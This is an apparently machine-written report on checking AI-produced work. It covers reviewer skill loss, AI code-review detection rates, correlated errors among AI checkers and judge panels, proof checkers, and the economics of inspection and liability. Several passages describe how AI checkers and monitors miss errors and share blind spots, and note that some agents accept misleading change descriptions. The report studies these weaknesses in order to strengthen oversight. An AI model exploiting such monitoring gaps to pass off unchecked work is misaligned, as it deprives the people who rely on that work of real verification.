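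Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If people and the automated checker supply independent evidence, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

d′² = B + K + G.

B is what people could detect without special training, K is what trained skill adds, and G is what the checker adds, which is zero when the checker fails. Suppose B is 0.25 and K is 2.46. Without the checker, d′² is the sum of B and K, 2.71, and reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of sound work catch 50% of the errors. With a checker whose G is 6.25, they catch 91%.

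Human skill, K, shrinks without practice or training, and both cost money. The organisation in the model chooses the amounts that minimise its total expected cost, including all the harm from missed errors. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors human skill would catch while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in their checkers.

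| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The numbers depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, but skill can be lost without anyone being careless. The organisation with the best checker foresees the loss and accepts it, because it misses only 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. This is sensible if each error does limited harm. If a single error during a failure could be a disaster, the organisation might prefer to guarantee a minimum detection rate. Guaranteeing a rate of 50% at all times would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and would not raise them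 for the other two.

A promise to retrain reviewers after a failure is not enough, because their skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. If they lose 10% of their skill per period and new training first helps after four periods, they need 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the minimum skill when the failure begins to avoid falling below that minimum.

The model assumes that the organisation knows its checker has failed. It also assumes that human skill and the checker can replace each other, which would be wrong if experts benefited more from the tool than novices do.

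Gan and Gan propose measuring the loss of skill by planting known errors in otherwise sound work, testing the same people with and without the checker, and repeating the test over time. Testing the checker alone would show whether it had become worse. These tests need to be large because, with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases, the uncertainty in d′² is about twice the loss that the model predicts for one period.

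The recommended practice, modelled on the reactor rules, combines a minimum amount of checking without AI, regular tests without AI, and supervised work for reviewers who fall below the minimum. The organisation would set the minimum by the share of errors it needs to catch, not by hours. It could also prepare for failures in other ways, such as postponing decisions or accepting more false alarms. If reviewers at the organisation with the best checker flagged 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%.

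Bodkin and colleagues instead propose "comprehension audits" for staff at AI developers. The people responsible for a piece of research would explain it to an independent examiner without help from AI, and work on it would stop if they could not. The audits might push staff to keep up their skills, but would not give them time to practise. Both schemes are still proposals.

### Does the loss matter?

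Losing a skill does no harm if checking doesn't require it. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills, although many people had expected the opposite. Generative AI might be different because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but Margondai and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis.

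Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested only skills that are useful for checking code, and the AI group still did worse. The quiz left out questions on writing code because AI can easily correct mistakes in syntax. This result is evidence against the most optimistic view. However, the programmers who asked the AI about concepts lost little, and Contractor and Reyes' students learned more with AI than without it. Employers may be able to protect skills by changing how juniors use AI, without limiting how much they use it.

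A long randomised trial could settle much of this. Gan and Gan suggest giving teams a checking tool in random order and regularly testing everyone without it. Comparing teams that have the tool with those still waiting for it would separate its effect from other causes of change, which the Polish study could not do. Randomly giving some teams extra training would show whether practice prevents the loss of skill. A trial of juniors would have to last years and assign them to different ways of using AI. Testing the Missing Junior Loop would also require employers to record how many people can find serious errors unaided, since the number of junior jobs does not measure this.

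Paying for practice would be worthwhile only if people became worse at detecting errors after years of less practice. Its value would then depend on how often the automated checker fails and whether a second automated checker would catch what the first one missed.

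## Can AI systems do the checking instead?

How much human skill an organisation needs to keep depends on how well machines can check work. Machine checking is attractive because it can be expanded by adding computing power, while expanding human review requires more trained people. A language model can look for mistakes in another model's work, a proof checker can confirm that an argument follows the rules of logic, and an AI tool can do part of a human reviewer's reading. Language models can read almost any kind of office work, but they also make mistakes.

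### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated reviewer made up of AI agents that search for bugs in parallel, try to confirm each one to weed out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change. After the company introduced the system, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The second figure presumably includes the agents' own comments, so the increase shows that more changes get a close look but doesn't show that fewer bugs get through. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they may ignore some doubtful comments without marking them. Anthropic also sells the tool, at about $15 to $25 per review.

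A better test of an AI reviewer is whether it catches bugs that people missed. Anthropic looked back at past failures of its claude.ai service and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would be a useful gain. In real use, though, engineers would also have had to pick out the correct warnings from the false alarms and act on them.

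Researchers outside the AI developers have run similar tests. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft collected 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed in open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change was merged, and the rest were found only later. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and had AI agents review that request without telling them it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 per review. A model released five months earlier found 47.7%.

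Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got a much weaker result in *CR-Bench-v2*, where the best agents they tested found only about a third of 174 known defects. Both teams tested the small model GPT-5-mini, which makes the two results easier to reconcile.

| AI reviewer | Test | Bugs | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Behind past claude.ai incidents | About a third |
| GPT-5-mini | Pereira and colleagues | Noticed after merging | 33.7% |
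| GPT-5-mini | *Software Factory* | Noticed after merging | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | *Software Factory* | Noticed after merging | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | *Software Factory* | Caught by people before merging | 79.6% |

GPT-5-mini found almost the same share of late-discovered bugs in both tests, although the agents worked differently. So most of the gap between the headline results probably comes from using newer models and including bugs that human reviewers had caught.

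The 71.9% may still be too optimistic for most companies. On 800 more tasks from two large private codebases at one company, the agents did up to 25.5% worse. The models could not have been trained on that code, and only 23% of its bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The agents also did worse on large changes. They mostly read code and seldom ran it, and some accepted a misleading description of what a change did, which is worrying if another AI writes the description.

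### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Adding a second checker to an unreliable one helps only if the second catches errors that the first misses. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% still get through.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of errors that each checker misses, so that q = 1 − d, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then

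share missed by both = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

When two checkers each miss 20% of errors, the share that gets past both is 4% + 16% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.25 therefore doubles that share, from 4% to 8%.

Researchers measured how much AI models' errors correlate by having 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, using five sets of test questions. Many models tend to answer "yes", so the researchers adjusted each model's cut-off to correct for this. After the adjustment, a pair of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. The figure would have been 9.3% if their errors were independent, so correlation added 4 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the average was 30.2%.

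Choosing a checker from a different model family helped surprisingly little. For this comparison, the researchers used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With the other method, that share was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

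By the formula, if both checkers miss 20% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of errors both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one checker with one that misses only 10% cuts it to 6.3%. A buyer should therefore care more about the second checker's accuracy than about who made it.

These models answered without reasoning first, and the best commercial models were not among them. But the errors of better models may be no more independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable.

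Larger panels suffer from the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

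Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, although independent judges of this quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

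AI models also make correlated errors on tasks that don't involve opinion. All 67 models tested in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have got those right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

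AI is also more likely to miss bugs that people miss. In the Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft test, Claude Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of the bugs they had missed, a correlation of about 0.17 by the formula above. Together, the people and the model found 82.1% of the bugs, ten percentage points more than the model alone. The test cannot include bugs that nobody has noticed yet, and those may be the hardest for both people and AI to find.

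An organisation can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, both have made a mistake. After the correction for saying "yes" too often, this test detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the questions. It cannot detect an error when both models consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

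### A different checker or a better one?

Experiments in which one model reviews another's work also suggest that quality matters more than variety. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer, without running the code, then submitted either the same program or a corrected version.

| Writer | Correct without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
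|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs when it reviewed them, but when it reviewed Claude's, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude fixed 3 of its own programs and broke 3. A reviewer that could only comment on or reject the work would not have broken any programs directly, so there is a good case for letting AI reviewers flag problems but not rewrite the work.

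Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit from using different models as reviewers. The study used 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude, with 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than Claude. The study was small, and Song, who worked alone, had to discard some data of uncertain origin.

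### AI-written peer reviews

Correlated errors matter in peer review because an editor asks several people to review a paper in the hope that they will notice different things. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference. If that is right and these reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews would have about a one in five chance of getting at least two from AI. With the correlation that Kohli measured, two AI reviews would be worth about 1.4 independent opinions, but an editor who didn't know that AI wrote them would count them as two.

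Some reviewers use AI even when it is banned. At ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a complete ban and others to a policy that allowed limited help. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help admitted at least one forbidden use.

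The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, and reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. This is mildly reassuring about allowing some AI help. But many reviewers in both groups used AI, so comparing the two policies can't show how AI itself affects a review. Reviewers could also give similar scores without catching the same errors.

AI reviews may be better than human ones. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 medical articles. In the other, editors of a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

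If AI reviews are this good, a conference has reason to use them openly. The AAAI-26 conference added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers and labelled it clearly, so editors knew which review came from a machine.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker doesn't share a language model's blind spots because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a checker as sound and deterministic, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs and always gives the same verdict on the same proof. The verdict doesn't depend on whether a person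 or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether the author was careless or dishonest.

Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement the author wanted. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a theorem about numbers that satisfy two contradictory conditions can be valid but have no content, because no such numbers exist. Authors can also add assumptions as extra axioms, so a careful reader has Lean list the axioms that a proof uses.

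A person therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions. If a theorem takes one line to state and 100 pages to prove, a proof checker removes almost all of the reading. It saves much less reading if the description of what a program should do is as long as the program.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows that software can help check AI-written proofs but still leaves much of the work to people. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, and about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone has to read the arguments in the other 400 or so. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The proof checker Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, but it would accept a valid proof of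 a statement with the wrong sign.

AI is also greatly reducing the work needed to write proofs about software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude found and fixed bugs before it could complete the proof.

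These proofs cover specific properties. For one library, they show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is far stronger than testing a sample of inputs, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the library works correctly.

Most office work has no formal statement to prove. Nobody could write down in Lean, for example, what would make Deloitte's findings about the welfare system right. But software can check some parts of such work. It can look up whether a cited book exists, at a few cents a paper, and recalculate the totals in a table. Ding and colleagues rank ways of checking from formal proof, through running tests and physical experiments, down to a model's opinion. An organisation that uses the strongest check available for each part of a document can save its reviewers' time for the parts that need judgement.

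### One radiologist and AI in place of two radiologists

The best evidence that AI can safely replace some human review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in The Lancet in January 2026. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram, or two if its risk score was among the highest.

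Interim results showed a 44% cut in reading work. Reading every mammogram once instead of twice would have cut it by 50%. The difference is largely because high-risk mammograms were still read twice.

Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of all cancers diagnosed at screening or before the next one, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers detected with AI might not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, so the higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous cancers.

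The Swedish trial had more encouraging results than the experiments on automation bias. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists did badly when researchers gave them wrong suggestions. In the Swedish trial, researchers didn't plant any mistakes in the AI's output, and the radiologists did better with it overall, even if it sometimes misled them.

These results support replacing the second radiologist for most women, but not the first, because a person still read every mammogram. They also come from a single, well-defined task. A consultancy could run a similar test by randomly assigning reports to either two reviewers or one reviewer with AI, then paying specialists to re-examine a sample from each group. Without the re-examination, it would not know how many errors either arrangement had missed.

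### False confidence or the only check that scales?

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. It lets more work count as verified, but if the AI checking the work makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it, those mistakes go undetected and the records look fine. Programmers disagree about how serious this is. Some of those quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that automated review catches style problems but misses subtle faults that break a system under load.

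In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of the comments written by the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were would have thought it was a good reviewer.

The argument for AI checking is that the realistic alternative is often no check at all. Companies such as Anthropic now produce more code than people can read closely, but an AI reviewer can read every change. Naito objects that an AI checker also makes mistakes, so someone must check the checker, and a person who relies on it to sign off is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. Naito is right about responsibility, but human reviewers also make mistakes, and employers rarely measure how many. An AI checker's mistakes are easier to measure because it can read thousands of documents with planted errors, whereas a person could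 get tired or suspect a test.

The earlier example helps show when each side is right. The firm produced 8,000 outputs a month with 160 errors, and its reviewers could read only one output in eight, so they missed 144 errors. Suppose the firm adds an AI reviewer that reads everything and catches a third of the errors, and that its misses are independent of the human reviewers' misses. The number of missed errors falls to 96. If the firm then stops human review, it misses 107, which is still fewer than with human review alone.

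False confidence in the AI reviewer does harm when it leads the firm to increase output too far. If the reviewer caught a third of errors and no human checked the work, the firm would miss more than the original 144 errors a month once monthly output passed 10,800, an increase of 35%. If the reviewer caught 72%, as Claude Opus 5 did on open-source code, the firm would miss only 45 at its current output and could triple that output and still miss fewer than 144. A manager who assumed 72% when the true figure was a third would expect 45 missed errors a month at current output and get 107.

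## How much checking is worth paying for, and who pays when it is skipped?

A check is worth paying for if the errors it catches would have cost more than the check. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, turned this into an inspection rule in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. The rule works well in a factory that pays for its own mistakes, but the firm that decides whether to check AI work often pays only a small part of the cost of a missed error.

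### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming's rule is for deciding whether a factory should inspect the parts it receives. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, k₂ the cost of repairing the finished product if the part is defective, and p the share of parts that are defective. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the factory should inspect every part if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and none if p is smaller. Each inspection costs k₁ and saves p × k₂ on average, so if one inspection is worth its cost, they all are, and inspecting only some of the parts is never the cheapest option.

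In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 to test each circuit, and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so testing all 60 circuits in each television wasted nearly $18. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The store did best to check every transaction, even though only one in a thousand was wrong.

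The rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product before shipping it, and that a defective part always fails this test. The factory therefore eventually finds and pays for every defect. A consultancy's report goes through no such test, so some of its errors may never be found.

The rule is easy to adjust for reviewers who miss errors. If the firm skips the check, each report costs it p × k₂ on average, where k₂ is now the cost of a missed error. If it checks, it pays k₁ and still misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so each report costs k₁ + p × (1 − d) × k₂. Checking is cheaper when

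p > k₁ / (d × k₂).

Suppose a check costs $40 and catches 60% of errors. A missed error costs the firm $500 and costs everyone affected, including the firm, $5,000 in total. The table shows the results for 1,000 reports, 5% of which contain an error.

| | For the firm | For everyone, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed error | $500 | $5,000 |
| Error rate above which checking pays | 13.3% | 1.3% |
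| Cost of checking 1,000 reports | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Harm avoided by catching 30 errors | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Net result of checking | $25,000 loss | $110,000 gain |

The firm would lose money by checking, so it skips a check that society needs. The 50 errors then do $250,000 of harm, of which the firm pays $25,000 and other people pay $225,000. Economists call the $225,000 an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people other than the party whose decision causes it.

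In this example, society would want even a second check. If another reviewer independently catches 60% of the errors that the first one missed, the second check raises detection by 24 percentage points. It is worth its $40 cost to society when the error rate is above 3.3%, but to the firm only above 33%. A third check would not be worth its cost to either.

Correcting errors also costs money. Deming could ignore the price of a replacement part because the factory has to replace a bad part whether it finds the defect early or late. A firm that misses an error in a report may never correct it, so the correction counts as a cost of checking. At $100 per correction, the firm's break-even error rate rises from 13.3% to 16.7%, while society's rate barely changes.

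### Cheaper and better-aimed checks

Cheaper checks can reduce the conflict between the firm's interests and everyone else's. In the test by Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, an AI review of a code change cost about $3. If an AI could check a report for $3 and catch a third of the errors, the firm would gain by using it whenever the error rate was above 1.8%. At an error rate of 5%, a profit-seeking firm would buy the AI check without outside pressure. But about 3.3% of reports would still contain an error, so a human check would still be worthwhile for society, and the firm would not pay for it.

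Sorting the reports by risk can help even more. Suppose the 5% average combines an error rate of 21% in the riskiest fifth of reports with 1% in the rest. The firm now gains by checking the risky fifth, because 21% is above its break-even rate. Checking the rest isn't worthwhile even for society, because 1% is below society's break-even rate. The same checks are therefore best for both, though it is difficult to know which reports are risky. Checking the 200 risky reports costs $8,000 and catches about 25 errors, while checking all 1,000 would cost $40,000 and catch 30.

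### Why a firm that checks nothing still needs samples

Deming's rule requires a firm to know the error rate, which it cannot learn if it never checks. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable. The engineer Papadakis calls this a critical assumption of the rule. The factory must monitor the process continuously, and no batches made while it was unstable may reach the inspection point. In several of the manufacturing cases Papadakis examined, quality never became good enough to stop inspecting every part.

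Deming disliked acceptance sampling, in which a factory inspects a few parts from each delivery and accepts or rejects the whole delivery based on the result. According to Baudin (2017), Deming thought this wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would get defective products. When each part has the same known chance of being defective, an inspector learns nothing new about the remaining parts from a sample. Sampling is useful when the error rate is unknown or might have changed.

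AI error rates can change suddenly when a developer replaces the model or employees start using it for harder tasks, and the change affects all the work at once. A firm that checks 100 randomly chosen reports out of 1,000 each month would spend $4,000 a month. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, its reviewers would find about three errors a month instead of the usual zero or one, with only a 5% chance of finding none.

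Managers can use the rule without knowing the detection probability, because they only need the share of checked reports in which reviewers find an error. That share is p × d, and checking is worthwhile when it exceeds k₁/k₂. In the example, the firm should check everything if more than 8% of its checks find an error, while the threshold for society is 0.8%. If reviewers find errors less often than that, this check isn't worth its cost, though a more thorough one might be.

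The firm also needs much less evidence than society does to justify skipping checks. If 36 random checks in a row find no errors, at a cost of $1,440, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below its break-even point. It would need 373 such checks in a row, costing almost $15,000, to be equally confident that the rate is below society's break-even point. A firm could therefore run an honest trial, conclude correctly that checking isn't worth the cost to the firm, and still leave other people exposed to serious harm.

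### The measurability gap and the Hollow Economy

Catalini and colleagues, whose Missing Junior Loop concerned the supply of future reviewers, extend this conflict from one firm to the whole economy. Their model compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost to automate falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

cost to verify = w × T / H,

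where w is the expert's wage, T is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right, and H is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors within milliseconds, but a venture capital investment can take years to fail. T covers this whole period because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until then.

Hiring better experts doesn't always make verification cheaper. If an expert with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but earns eight times the wage, each verification costs twice as much.

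In the model, a firm automates a task when AI costs less than the human wage. It has a person check the result when verification costs less than the verification budget B, the most the firm will pay to avoid a failure. The two comparisons divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
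| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

B corresponds to p × d × k₂ in the inspection rule, the average harm that a check avoids. In the worked example, this is $15 per report for the firm and $150 for society, and the check costs $40. The firm's reports are therefore in the Runaway Risk Zone, but they would be in the Safe Industrial Zone if the firm paid for all the harm.

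Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. They expect it to widen because computing power grows faster than human experience. The gap can be misleading, though. If AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to verify 60%, the gap is zero. But if only 40% of tasks are in both groups, AI can cheaply do another 20% that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from this unverified work.

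They call the resulting harm the "Trojan Horse" externality and write it as

harm = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × A.

A is the amount of AI labour, s is the share people can verify, and τ, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the AI's work matches what people intended. If τ is 0.9 and people can verify 60% of 1,000 units of AI labour, the harm is 40 units. If AI labour grows to 5,000 units and people can verify only 30% of it, the harm rises to 350 units, even though τ is still 0.9.

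If this continues, the result is what Catalini and colleagues call the Hollow Economy. Measured output grows very fast, but more and more of it only looks useful, and producing it takes resources away from people. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), firms have an incentive to use agents that do well on visible measures, such as speed or volume, without proper human verification. Each firm also has too little reason to improve its checks, because its competitors benefit too from the tools and records of failures it produces.

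Some of the model's results follow from simple logic. The verified share of AI work can't exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to verify. A bigger verification budget can only add to the tasks worth verifying. The more of the harm a firm has to pay for, the larger its best verification budget.

The frightening results depend on stronger assumptions. The model assumes that AI labour people can't verify adds nothing to useful production, even when the work is correct. In the worked example, however, 950 of the 1,000 unchecked reports are sound, and clients would presumably benefit from them. The model also assumes that misaligned work depletes the economy's capital, so enough misaligned work must shrink the economy. It fixes wages and the growth of computing power in advance, although experts' wages would probably change if verification became scarce.

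Catalini and colleagues say the model's predictions can be tested, but they haven't tested them on data. Instead, they offer historical parallels, such as the collapse of Zillow's home-buying business in 2021 after its pricing algorithm overvalued houses. That case shows that an unchecked algorithm can ruin a business line, but Zillow bore much of the loss itself. The Hollow Economy is best treated as a description of what could happen if firms rarely paid for the harm their unchecked work caused.

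As a remedy, Catalini and colleagues propose making deployers pay. One of them, Wu, presented the idea to the public at a California state senator's town hall in July 2026. In the slides, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026), Wu puts it under the heading "Price the risk" and predicts that liability for unchecked output would make safety a competitive advantage.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

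At an error rate of 5%, the firm in the worked example saves money by checking if a missed error costs it more than $1,333. That is $833 more than it pays now and about a quarter of the total harm, so the firm would have a financial reason to check without having to pay for all the harm.

The penalty has to be much larger if most errors go unnoticed. If one missed error in ten leads to a penalty, the average penalty must be at least $8,333 to have the same effect, and if one in a hundred does, it must be at least $83,333. Refunds, court sanctions, liability law and insurance differ mainly in how likely the firm is to pay and whether the payment is related to the harm.

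### Refunds and lost reputation

Australia's federal government sought a refund from Deloitte for the welfare report with the invented references. In October 2026, Western Australia's government also asked Deloitte for a quick refund, over a A$166,000 report on merging three universities. Deloitte had disclosed in that report that it used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread (Stanciuc, 2026, *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report*).

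Outsiders again found the errors. A Reddit user pointed out references to sources that don't exist. Deloitte called these errors minor, and the government ordered it to correct and reissue the report, as Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) also reported. Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix. In one, two costs of a merger between Curtin University and the University of Western Australia added up to A$659 million, but the report gave the total as A$399 million.

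The government said it had been told that the errors did not change the modelling or the findings, the same assurance Deloitte had given about its federal report. If that is true, the wrong total did little harm. But the government, which was the client, seems not to have checked this itself, and a reader who has just found a A$260 million mistake has good reason to want an independent recalculation.

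A refund can't exceed the fee, however much harm the error could do. The A$260 million discrepancy was more than 1,500 times what the government paid for the report. *Magic pudding* (Lucas and Guthrie, 2026) describes the proposed merger as worth A$7.6 billion, so even a full refund would be trivial compared with the cost of a bad decision about the merger.

Refunds also give firms little reason to check their work if errors are rarely exposed. Suppose 5% of a consultancy's reports contain an embarrassing error, a check catches 60% of these, and outsiders expose one missed error in ten. If each exposed error led to a refund of about A$97,600, as in the federal case, the firm could justify spending only about A$293 on checking each report. That might pay for looking up the references, but not for repeating the analysis. A contract that set a fixed payment for every invented source would give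 a stronger incentive, and the client could enforce it without proving harm.

The Western Australian case doesn't prove that the federal refund failed to deter Deloitte. The report appears to date from 2025, so Deloitte may have finished it before the refund became public that October. Judging the refund's effect would require comparing error rates in similar reports written before and after it.

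Some clients may not want to press for a refund, since a public dispute draws attention to their own failure to check. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, November 2025) describes a Canadian provincial government's health workforce report in which Deloitte cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that the document cost C$1.6 million and that, according to internal emails, Deloitte helped write the government's response to press questions. A client that works with its supplier on the public explanation is unlikely to criticize that supplier strongly.

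Errors can damage a firm's reputation even when there is no fee to refund. In October 2025, KPMG published a report on how organisations use AI agents. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London later told the Financial Times that the report misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). GPTZero, the AI detection company, attributed the mistakes to AI.

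KPMG was unlucky that the report made false claims about large organisations, which could recognise the errors at once. Even so, the report stayed online for about eight months. A false claim about a market trend, or about a small company that never read the report, might still be online.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much business KPMG or Deloitte lost. Stanciuc notes that PwC has had similar trouble, which makes three of the four largest accounting and consulting firms. Clients may be less likely to leave as a result, since few large competitors have a better record. The first firm that can prove its reports are reliable also has a chance to win clients.

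### Court sanctions

Courts have been penalizing people for AI errors longer than anyone else. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases invented by ChatGPT. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, a count taken from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris.

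Lawyers who skip the checking can face serious penalties. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. Three filings had contained fictitious or inaccurate citations. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 fabrications in one lawyer's filings. The lawyer was fined and referred to the bar, and the referral is a much greater threat than the fine because it can lead to the loss of a lawyer's licence.

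The number of cases is still rising. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of suspected and confirmed UK cases, which reached 76 on 3 September 2026 (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 less than eight weeks later (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

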